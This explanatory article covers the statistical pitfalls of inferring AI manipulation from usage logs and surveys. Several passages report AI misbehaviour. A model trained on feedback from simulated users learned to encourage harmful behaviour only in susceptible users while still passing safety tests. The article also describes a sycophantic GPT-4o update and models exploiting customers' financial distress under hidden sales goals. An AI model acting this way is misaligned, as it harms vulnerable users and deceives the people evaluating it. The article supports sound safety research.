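# Selection bias and confounding when inferring AI manipulation from usage data

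## From usage records to a claim of manipulation

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that converse with the public. Their use produces data, which includes conversations, ratings of answers, and records of visits and cancellations, sometimes linked to surveys or public posts. Companies and outside researchers search this data for signs that an assistant manipulates its users, often by running an automated classifier over a large sample of conversations and counting how many it marks. The count is easy to get but hard to interpret. It can rise because the assistant has become more manipulative, but also because more people have begun to bring their troubles to it or because a different set of people has started to rate answers. Confounding and selection bias are two common reasons people draw wrong conclusions about causes from such data.

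### Why developers look

Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can be based partly on user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for an update to GPT-4o. The updated model was so sycophantic (ready to flatter and agree at the user's expense) that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

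A model can raise such a score by answering better or by manipulating the person who gives it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a model trained for human approval, with no constraint on its behaviour, probably has an incentive to get that approval by any means possible.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, for several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a language model playing the user. In one setting, the user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement.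 Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. It scored no differently on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before this training.

Because the experiment used simulated users, it shows what the incentive can produce but provides little evidence about any assistant on the market. Developers still have a reason to look at real conversations, since the standard tests missed the problem. Averages can also hide it. If susceptible users account for 2% of conversations and the assistant misbehaves in half of those, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point.

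### What the records leave out

A company's own conversation logs come closest to a full record, but even they have gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They included only users who let the company use their data to improve models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

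A transcript also doesn't record what happens after the conversation ends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often an assistant distorts people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They classified 1.5 million Claude conversations, one transcript at a time to protect privacy. Because a single transcript rarely reveals what a person values or did next, they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as a likely lower bound, because people who regret a decision have no particular reason to return to the chatbot to report it.

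Ratings come only from people who choose to rate, and they record how an answer felt at the time. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with distortion potential got more thumbs-up than average, while those with signs of distorted actions, which often included regret, got fewer. Records of visits and cancellations contain no conversation content, so a person who may be coming back daily because the assistant is useful looks the same as one who can't stop. Surveys can add information about people's feelings and lives offline, but only for those who respond, and public posts come from people who have an experience they want to share.

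Outsiders mostly work with conversations that users have donated or that a research platform has published. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of donated chats from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, notes that compulsive return to the app may not show up within a recorded conversation, and that donors may differ from other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recruited only people who reported psychological harm, which is a sensible way to learn what such conversations look like but can't show how common they are. *RAW* (2026) points out that LMSYS, one of the best-known published collections, has no timestamps or user identifiers, so an analyst can't track trends or tell whether fifty conversations came from one person. Enthusiasts and testers are also overrepresented among LMSYS users.

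### Behaviour, effect and manipulation

A behaviour claim is a claim that one version of an assistant acts differently from another in the same context. For example, given the same message from a nurse asking whether she should quit her job and open a café, the old version might list reasons for and against, while the new version might offer almost nothing but encouragement.

An effect claim holds that the assistant's behaviour changed the nurse's beliefs, feelings or actions. If she had already signed the lease and would have opened the café whatever the assistant wrote, the behaviour claim is true but the effect claim about her decision is false. If she was undecided and the encouragement persuaded her, the effect claim is true. She still may not have been manipulated, because the assistant's reasons may have been accurate, it may have stated openly that it was making the case in favour,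 and she may be glad it persuaded her. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that persuasion alone is not manipulation, since people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. A manipulation claim must therefore also specify something about how the influence worked.

Experiments also show a gap between a model's behaviour and its effect on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave a model a covert goal, such as winning people over to a public policy, and for some participants they also instructed it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such cues with the instruction and 8.8% without it, but the two groups did not differ significantly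 in whether they changed their minds, signed a petition or donated part of their bonus. A classifier that counted cues in these conversations would therefore have found a more than threefold difference between groups with no detectable difference in outcome. In the finance and health studies, the instruction did produce more belief change, on one measure in each.

Good designs therefore measure behaviour and effect separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) first checks, across 10,022 conversations, whether the chatbot raised more considerations for the participant's initial leaning than against it, then examines what people chose. To measure effects, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a single underlying model and instructed it to be either sycophantic or neutral. The researchers therefore knew and controlled which behaviour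 each participant encountered, unlike in ordinary usage data, where nobody assigns the behaviour.

### What would make it manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions vary (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but are careful not to present them as a checklist. Usage logs alone are not enough to determine any of the four, though they provide more evidence about some than others.

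A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Direct evidence of an incentive comes from the training set-up, which outsiders seldom see. User ratings can provide indirect evidence. If conversations with distortion potential earn more thumbs-up, and the developer trains on those ratings, then training would tend to reward such conversations. Even so, a system may never act on the incentive.

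Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which implies nothing about an inner life. Including intent in a definition of manipulation separates systematic patterns from accidents. Logs are most useful for making this distinction, because an analyst can look for a tactic that recurs with the users on whom it works and disappears with the rest, as happened in the simulated therapy sessions. A developer can often read the model's written reasoning as well, but this needs caution because Williams and colleagues found in the 2024 training experiment that the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appeal to the user's own well-being.

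*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A transcript shows what the assistant disclosed but very little of what the user understood. Researchers can ask users, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Harm* is even harder to establish. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it, but usage logs don't record how the person's life would have gone otherwise.

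How much usage logs can show about manipulation depends on how it is defined. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and they treat that process as a harm whether or not it succeeds. Under this definition, the text of a reply is direct evidence, because an appeal to guilt is visible in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which a transcript will rarely reveal. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires. The same conversations could therefore support a finding of manipulation under one definition and fall well short under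 another, so a study's finding is hard to interpret unless it states which definition it used.

### Cause, common cause and common effect

The effect claim, like the harm criterion, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In statisticians' notation for potential outcomes, Y(1) is what the nurse does after the one-sided answer and Y(0) is what she does after the balanced one, with 1 for quitting and 0 for staying. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Since she gets only one answer, nobody observes both terms.

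With many users one can compare averages, but the comparison in the logs has two parts:

observed difference = (average effect on those who got the one-sided answer) + (difference between the groups that would have existed anyway)

Suppose 30% of people who got a one-sided answer quit their jobs, compared with 20% of those who got a balanced one. If 28% of the first group would have quit even after a balanced answer, the one-sided answer raised their quitting rate by only 2 percentage points. The other 8 points come from differences between the groups that existed before the assistant answered.

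There is good reason to expect such a gap, because users influence the answers they get. Someone who praises her café, for example, will tend to get a reply that praises it too. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) states formally that earlier turns affect which message appears, so comparing people who received different messages mixes the effect of the message with the traits of the people who steered the conversation towards it.

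Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, classify these problems using diagrams in which an arrow means "causes". In the diagram for confounding, smoking has an arrow to carrying matches and another to lung cancer, with no arrow between matches and cancer. People who carry matches get more lung cancer, but taking the matches away would not prevent it. Smoking is the confounder, a common cause of the two things under study. In the café example, the nurse's enthusiasm takes the place of smoking, the one-sided answer takes the place of the matches, and quitting takes the place of cancer. The usual correction is to compare people with the same level of enthusiasm, which works only to the extent that the log records enthusiasm.

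In a diagram of selection bias, arrows from two causes point to a common effect. For example, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated to each other. In a study of heart patients only, patients without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else must have caused their disease. Restricting the data to people with the common effect creates an association that does not exist in the population.

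Selecting conversations that users rated can create the same bias as selecting people with heart disease. Take 4,000 conversations in which flattery by the assistant and a crisis in the user's life are unrelated, with 1,000 conversations for each combination. Suppose users rate 10% of conversations that involve flattery, a crisis or both, and 2% of the rest. The rated sample has 100 conversations with both, 100 with flattery only, 100 with a crisis only and 20 with neither. Half of the rated conversations with flattery involve a crisis (100 of 200), compared with 83% of those without flattery (100 of 120). An analyst who has only the rated conversations will find that crises are less common when the assistant flatters the user, and may conclude that flattery protects people.

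Collecting more usage data doesn't remove bias from confounding or selection. Hernán and colleagues note that chance associations shrink as the sample grows, while those produced by the causal structure remain. A better analysis of the same data can't always solve the problem either. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) constructs two worlds, one in which chatbot answers cause people to make extra searches and one in which they don't, that produce exactly the same logs. An analyst can't tell them apart without something from outside the logs, such as randomisation or an assumption the analyst is prepared to defend.

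### The flagged-rate identity

Behaviour claims face a simpler problem, and a line of arithmetic makes it visible. The flagged rate is the share of conversations that a classifier marks as showing a given problem. The context mix is the distribution of users, topics and earlier messages to which the assistant is responding. For any version of an assistant,

flagged rate = sum over contexts of (share of that context) × (probability of a flag in that context under this version)

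Suppose every conversation is either personal or about a task, such as coding or translation, and the classifier flags 4% of personal conversations and 0.2% of task conversations. If personal conversations make up 10% of traffic, the overall flagged rate is 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.58%. If their share grows to 20%, the rate becomes 0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 0.2% = 0.96%. The flagged rate rises by about two thirds even though the assistant answers every message as it did before.

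The same totals can come about in other ways:

| Situation | Personal talk, share of traffic | Flags in personal talk | Flags in task talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.58% |
| More personal talk, same assistant | 20% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.96% |
| Same mix, worse assistant | 10% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.96% |
| Less personal talk, worse assistant | 5% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.58% |

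The last row is probably the most worrying. The assistant's results in personal conversations have become nearly twice as bad, but the total has not changed.

Real contexts differ about as much as the invented ones. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion potential in roughly 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality. The mix of contexts also changes over time. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

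Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared how much rates of misbehaviour varied within the lifetime of one model version with how much they varied between versions. For the median category, the variation within a version was larger, though the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while a version was in use, so not all of the variation within a version comes from the users. Still, a change in a flagged rate after a new version's release is weak evidence about that version if the rate varied as much under the old one.

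The identity also suggests checking whether a change remains when the mix is held fixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applied this check to GPT-4.1, whose responses to users in vulnerable states had drifted over four weeks. The drift remained when the distribution of user states was fixed at its first-week values, which counts against a change in the mix as the explanation. It doesn't rule out such a change, because two people in the same recorded state may disclose very different things. The method has this weakness in general. For example, "personal talk" covers both a question about a birthday present and a suicidal crisis, and if the balance between those shifts, the probability of a flag in personal talk will change even though the assistant has not.

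Holding the mix of conversations fixed can also remove part of the assistant's effect, because the context includes the earlier messages of a conversation, and the assistant wrote about half of them. A version that draws people out will produce more personal talk, and the adjustment will subtract some of that effect. Sharma and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the rise they saw in Claude's feedback data, noting that a new model may change which users come and how they behave.

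## Vulnerable people choosing heavy use

The mix of contexts in usage data depends partly on who uses the assistant and how often, which users decide for themselves. Lonely or anxious people have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot. If they become heavy users more often than others do, heavy users will be more distressed on average than other users, even if the assistant has never affected anyone. Researchers call this self-selection, meaning that people sort themselves into the group under study for reasons that also affect the outcome. It is a form of confounding, here with vulnerability as the common cause of heavy use and distress.

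Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 were vulnerable before they started using it. Half of the vulnerable users and a tenth of the rest become heavy users. Distress affects 40% of vulnerable users and 5% of the rest, however much they use the assistant.

| | Heavy users | Of these, distressed | Other users | Of these, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 500 | 200 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
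| Not vulnerable | 900 | 45 (5%) | 8,100 | 405 (5%) |
| All | 1,400 | 245 (17.5%) | 8,600 | 605 (7.0%) |

In the table, heavy users are two and a half times as likely to be distressed as other users, but the assistant caused none of that distress, and cutting off their access would help nobody. The gap disappears within each of the first two rows, but seeing this requires data on vulnerability. A company's usage data doesn't record it, and an outside researcher's survey usually has only a rough measure.

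### Voice mode, chosen and assigned

Two studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab directly observed self-selection. OpenAI announced them in March 2025 in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, and Phang, Lampe and colleagues reported on both in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

The researchers built 25 classifiers for emotional content, each using a language model to answer one question, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name. In a first sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. The researchers had expected real-time speech to draw people into emotional use, and this evidence alone seems to support that.

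The main platform analysis covered more than 3 million conversations. It compared people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, on at least one day with a random sample of the feature's users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. Even among heavy users, emotional use was rare. In a subset of about 6,000 who wrote mostly in English, most almost never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in over half of their conversations. The researchers also offered both groups a pop-up survey and got 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

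Phang and colleagues tracked the heavy users over three months but could not determine what caused their emotional use. It stayed flat or declined for most people and rose for a small group. The researchers knew too little about that group to tell whether the model's behaviour or events in their lives caused the increase.

The second study was a randomised trial. Participants got a ChatGPT account, which they had to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and $100 if they completed the study. The researchers assigned each person to text, an emotionally distant voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or no set topic, which made nine conditions. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and dropout on this scale can itself cause bias.

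When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text or voice, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. The assistant's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice condition. The researchers concluded that the gap on the platform arises because people who want emotional engagement choose voice mode. Differences from ordinary use might have hidden an effect in the trial, since nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT by voice before and most had to talk about set topics. Still, if voice caused most of a three- to tenfold gap, some of that gap should have appeared under random assignment.

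### The amount of use was still a choice

In the trial's other main result, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it. Although the trial was randomised, the link between heavy use and loneliness is as observational as the platform data. The researchers randomised the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. The MIT Media Lab describes the trial as a search for causal insight into platform features and types of usage, but it could give that insight only for the mode and the topic.

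The first reports of the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described better outcomes for voice users when the analysis held usage time constant. That adjustment is risky because usage time comes after the assignment and may depend on it. If an engaging voice keeps mildly lonely people talking for an hour, but text does so only for very lonely people, then the hour-long users in the two groups are not similar people. Fang, Liu and colleagues revised the analysis in October 2025 and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, while people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every condition.

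How much participants said they socialised at the start doesn't explain the decline in socialising among heavy ChatGPT users. Those who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was tiny (−0.09). They also tended to gain some social contact over the month, as one would expect if a low starting score is partly due to chance, whereas longer use correlated with a decline (−0.217). Longer use also predicted less socialising at the end in a regression that controlled for the starting level.

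Something the questionnaires missed could still explain both heavier use and worse outcomes. For example, a participant who loses a job in the second week has more hours to spend with a chatbot and sees fewer colleagues. There is also a little indirect evidence that time spent does not itself have a large effect. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If that condition lengthened use and longer use did harm, some of the harm should appear in the condition's average, but Fang and colleagues found no significant difference. This null result is weak evidence because each condition had only about 109 people and most participants did little more than the minimum. Settling the question would take a trial that assigns the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to stop.

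### Companionship and depression in surveys

Vulnerable people may also use an assistant for different purposes without using it more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with fewer close friends and relatives did not use the chatbots more intensively, but they were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using them. Those who gave that reason reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48, with intensity held constant). More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall in the survey data, so a study that measured only intensity would have missed the lower well-being among people seeking companionship.

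In a model that includes the size of a person's social network, the companionship coefficient is −0.22. The two models differ in other ways too, so network size may not account for the whole drop, but one would expect a drop if isolation contributed to both companionship use and low well-being. The outcome measure adds to the difficulty because it includes questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone with few friends will tend to score lower almost by definition.

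Zhang and colleagues found that the link between using chatbots for companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them, but only when companionship was measured by people's stated main reason for use. They suggest that relying on chatbots for company may build a habit of turning to them instead of to people, or that people with low well-being may both seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensively.

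Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About 10% used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

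Only personal use, not use for work or school, was associated with more depressive symptoms. Troubled people could be turning to chatbots for help, or personal conversations with chatbots could be harmful. "Personal use" is also a broad category. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether people were using AI for emotional advice, to look things up or to improve their writing.

Depressive symptoms also did not rise steadily with use. On a 27-point scale, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Harmful exposures usually do more damage at higher doses, but these two estimates are too imprecise to show which group had worse symptoms. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, depressive symptoms leading to more AI use,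 or neither.

### Confounder, moderator or mediator

So far, vulnerability has appeared only as a confounder. It can also play two other roles, and an adjustment that is right for one role can be badly wrong for another.

Vulnerability is a moderator if the size of the assistant's effect depends on it. Suppose that, among the same 10,000 users, heavy use raises distress from 40% to 50% among the vulnerable and has no effect on anyone else. The distress rate among all heavy users rises from 17.5% to 21.1%, which an analyst could easily attribute to a little more self-selection. Analyzing the two groups separately shows a 10-point effect among the vulnerable and none among the rest. But if the analyst adjusts for vulnerability and reports a single average effect for all users, the estimate is one percentage point, because only a tenth of users are vulnerable.

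Vulnerability is a mediator if the assistant causes it and it then leads to distress. Suppose a company randomly gives 1,000 new users a version that encourages them to confide in it instead of their friends, and gives another 1,000 a neutral version. None of them is vulnerable at the start. Two months later, 300 users of the first version and 100 users of the second have withdrawn from their friends, and this is visible in their chats. Distress affects 40% of the withdrawn users and 5% of the rest. The first version has 155 distressed users and the second has 85, and the difference of 70 is an effect of the assistant.

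If an analyst adjusts for the vulnerability visible in the chats, the adjusted effect is zero, since 40% of withdrawn users and 5% of the others are distressed under either version. The adjustment hides the harm because the assistant caused distress by making users withdrawn, and the analyst has held withdrawal constant.

Splitting users by vulnerability removes a real effect here, whereas in the first example it removed a false one. The rates within each group are the same in both examples (40% against 40% and 5% against 5%), so no statistical test on those rates can tell the two situations apart. Measuring vulnerability before a person first uses the assistant can help, because the assistant can't have caused vulnerability that was already there.

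Usage data rarely includes a measure of vulnerability from before use began. Phang and colleagues applied their broadest classifiers, including those for loneliness and vulnerability, to whole conversations, so an analyst who adjusted for those labels would be adjusting for something the assistant may have helped to create. Even a questionnaire at the start of a study comes late for long-time chatbot users, and half of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed had used Character.AI for over a year. Loneliness can also play several roles at once, since a lonely person may be more likely to download a companion app, more easily hurt by what it says, and lonelier after six months of using it.

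### Assistants that treat vulnerable users differently

A moderator can work through the person, as when the same reply hurts one reader more than another, or through the assistant, if it gives vulnerable people different replies. The best-known demonstration of the second is a 2024 training experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who rewarded it. The susceptible simulated users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others had backgrounds suggesting independence. The targeting still appeared when the researchers removed the hint of gullibility, so any recognisable difference between the two groups seems to have been enough.

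This kind of targeting makes it harder to test claims about the effect of harmful replies. To estimate how a harmful reply affects vulnerable people, an analyst needs some vulnerable people who received an ordinary reply. The more accurately the assistant targets vulnerable people, the fewer of them receive ordinary replies. If it targets them perfectly, none do, and the analyst can only compare vulnerable people who got harmful replies with other people who got ordinary ones. That comparison mixes the effect of the reply with the effect of being vulnerable.

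Later studies that used real users' reactions have mostly reported cruder failures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly on a signal derived from users' Love Reactions. With a heavy weight on that signal, the model overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Models trained to predict this approval also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little on the quality of the latest reply. This confounds the training signal, because an already happy user's thumbs-up is credited to the latest reply. The developers decided against optimising for these signals directly and used them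 only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

More recent evidence of targeting involves instructions to a model rather than training on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that businesses deploy on their websites. In one of their examples, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as a reason.

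The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then measured how often a reply used that sentence as leverage, and calculated

targeting = (rate with the goal − rate without it, vulnerable customer) − (rate with the goal − rate without it, matched customer)

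This is a difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group, which removes any general increase in pushiness. Across the nine open models, an overt sales goal produced 6.7 percentage points of targeting for customers who disclosed distress and 10.4 points for those who disclosed financial strain. Having nobody to talk to made no difference to targeting, and models exploited customers' lack of knowledge less than they exploited its presence. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the sales goal.

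The researchers wrote both versions of each message, so the difference can't come from vulnerable customers asking different questions, as it could in ordinary logs. This makes the result good evidence for a behaviour claim, but it is not evidence for an effect claim because no real customer received the replies. None of these three later studies shows a deployed assistant learning from user ratings to single out susceptible users.

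### Adjustment and the emulated trial

If vulnerability is a confounder, adjusting for it removes more of the bias when researchers measure it more accurately. In the original example, where use has no effect, suppose a questionnaire identifies 60% of the vulnerable users and mislabels no one else. That leaves 400 vulnerable users in the "not vulnerable" group, where distress is 11.4% among heavy users and 5.8% among others. Adjustment reduces the overall gap from 10.5 to 5.2 percentage points, so about half of the spurious gap remains.

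Target trial emulation is a more disciplined approach. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it with observational data. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* lists the parts of such a protocol: eligibility, interventions, assignment, outcomes, follow-up, causal contrast and statistical analysis. Writing this protocol forces researchers to fix a starting point and separate what came before it from what came after, which reduces the risk of adjusting for a mediator. Because the data still lack random assignment, researchers have to adjust for the common causes they measured and hope that the unmeasured ones don't matter much.

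Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, applied this to an earlier set of surveys, from June 2024 to January 2025. They weighted the data and compared depressive symptoms at a later survey between people who used AI multiple times a week or more and people who used it less or not at all. Of the 19,099 people at the start, 2,862 (15.0%) were frequent users, and only 3,109 (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. On the same 27-point scale as before, frequent users' symptoms changed by 0.18 points *less* than other people's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more.

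This counts against a sizeable average effect. The interval excludes the gaps of 0.86 and 1.08 points in the 2025 survey, although those gaps were for daily use and the emulation used a lower threshold for frequent use. Imperfect adjustment for vulnerability is also unlikely to explain the result, because remaining self-selection of the kind in the worked example would make frequent users look worse, and they didn't.

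The emulation could also have missed harm in other ways. Frequent users at the first survey had already been using AI, so any depression it had caused by then would be part of their starting score. Adjusting for that score, or measuring change from it, would hide the harm, as adjusting for a mediator would. The surveys also ended in January 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and counted every kind of AI use together.

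An effect confined to a few people would be very hard to detect. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included about 470 of them. If AI use raised the score by 10 points, a severe deterioration, in 1% of these users, it would affect about five people and raise the group's average by 0.1 points. Perlis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect differed between kinds of people (p = 0.81), but a test on so few frequent users would probably miss a group that small. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes them as saying that the earlier survey findings may have come from confounding, but that they can't rule out substantial effects in a very small subset of people.

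### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When a confounder is missing from the data, an analyst can still ask how strong it would have to be to explain the result. The E-value is one answer. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to account for the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

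E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The odds ratio of 1.29 in the 2025 survey of US adults overstates the risk ratio because depression was common in the sample. The usual shortcut for common outcomes is to take the square root of the odds ratio, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.14 and an E-value of 1.53, or 1.35 for the lower end of the confidence interval. Converting the odds ratio with the survey's rate of depression among less frequent users (25.9%) gives a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of 1.69. Treating 1.29 as a risk ratio would give an E-value of 1.90 and overstate how robust the finding is to unmeasured confounding.

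An E-value between 1.5 and 1.7 isn't much protection. Perlis and colleagues had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they name as a possible confounder. Suppose that a history of depression makes current depression four times as likely, and that 31% of daily users have such a history compared with 20% of everyone else. If AI use has no effect at all, the risk ratio will be

(1 + 3 × 0.31) / (1 + 3 × 0.20) = 1.21

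which is the whole association. These figures are invented, but they're not extravagant. The calculation shows that confounding could explain the survey's result, and it takes evidence such as the emulated trial to suggest that it did. E-values also say nothing about reverse causation or about who agreed to take the survey.

### Selection, harm, or both

For the average user, I think the evidence favours selection. I base this on two results from different methods: the voice gap did not reappear when researchers assigned the mode, and the emulated trial found no increase in depression. In *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, Montag and Becker (2026) argue more generally that AI use by itself won't explain why a person falls ill, because genetics, personality, stress and social support all contribute to mental illness and interact with one another and with technology use.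 They also think that people's motives matter, since relying on a chatbot for work is different from relying on it in place of friends. They point out that radio, comic books and television all caused similar alarm.

This is a good argument against single-cause explanations, but AI could still be one cause among several. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though it doesn't by itself explain why one smoker gets the disease and another doesn't. Montag and Becker don't deny that AI could contribute. They suggest that sycophancy may draw in vulnerable people in particular, and they call for safer products and for regulators to do more.

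The case for harm is strongest if the harm falls on a small group. Emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small minority even among heavy users, and the heaviest users in the trial did worse, which their starting sociability doesn't explain. If a few people were badly affected and most were not, the average effect would still be near zero, so the emulated trial is weak evidence against this possibility. The evidence for it is also weak, because the heaviest users chose their own hours.

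Even if heavy use harms some people, it doesn't follow that the assistant manipulated them. Someone who stays up until three every night talking to an entirely honest chatbot may well end up miserable. Perlis and colleagues recorded how often people used AI, but not what it said to them.

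## Distress as a cause of chatbot use

Long-standing vulnerability can explain why heavy users are more distressed than light users, but many people become especially vulnerable only when something goes wrong. Someone whose partner leaves in March may sleep badly through April and be talking to a chatbot every night by May. An analyst who looks at her records in May will find a heavy user in distress and may blame the chatbot, even though the distress led to the use. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is actually the cause.

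Reverse causation differs from a stable confounder in its timing. A lifelong tendency to anxiety, for example, can keep a person's distress and chatbot use high year after year, without either changing first. In reverse causation, distress changes first and use follows. Adjusting for vulnerability measured in January would not account for the distress of a woman whose partner left in March, because she was fine in January. To see which changed first, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly.

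### Which came first

Researchers with at least two surveys of the same people often fit a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable at the next survey from both variables at the current one:

distress at next survey = a × distress now + b × use now + error

use at next survey = c × use now + d × distress now + error

The coefficients a and c measure how much each variable persists. A positive b means heavier users go on to be more distressed than their current distress would predict. A positive d means distressed people go on to use the chatbot more than their current use would predict. If d is positive and b is near zero, the data look like reverse causation.

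In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They measured dependence on AI with five statements adapted from smartphone-addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI. Pupils with more depressive symptoms in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn (d = 0.104, in standardised units), and the result for anxiety was similar (0.078). Dependence on AI in spring did not significantly predict depressive symptoms or anxiety in autumn (both 0.018).

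The pupils' motives fit this account. Depressed and anxious pupils became more inclined to use AI for escape or company, and both motives predicted later dependence, while using AI for entertainment or information did not. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. However, their definition of AI included voice assistants and social robots, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, which means few of these pupils can have had much experience with a modern chatbot.

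### Stable differences in disguise

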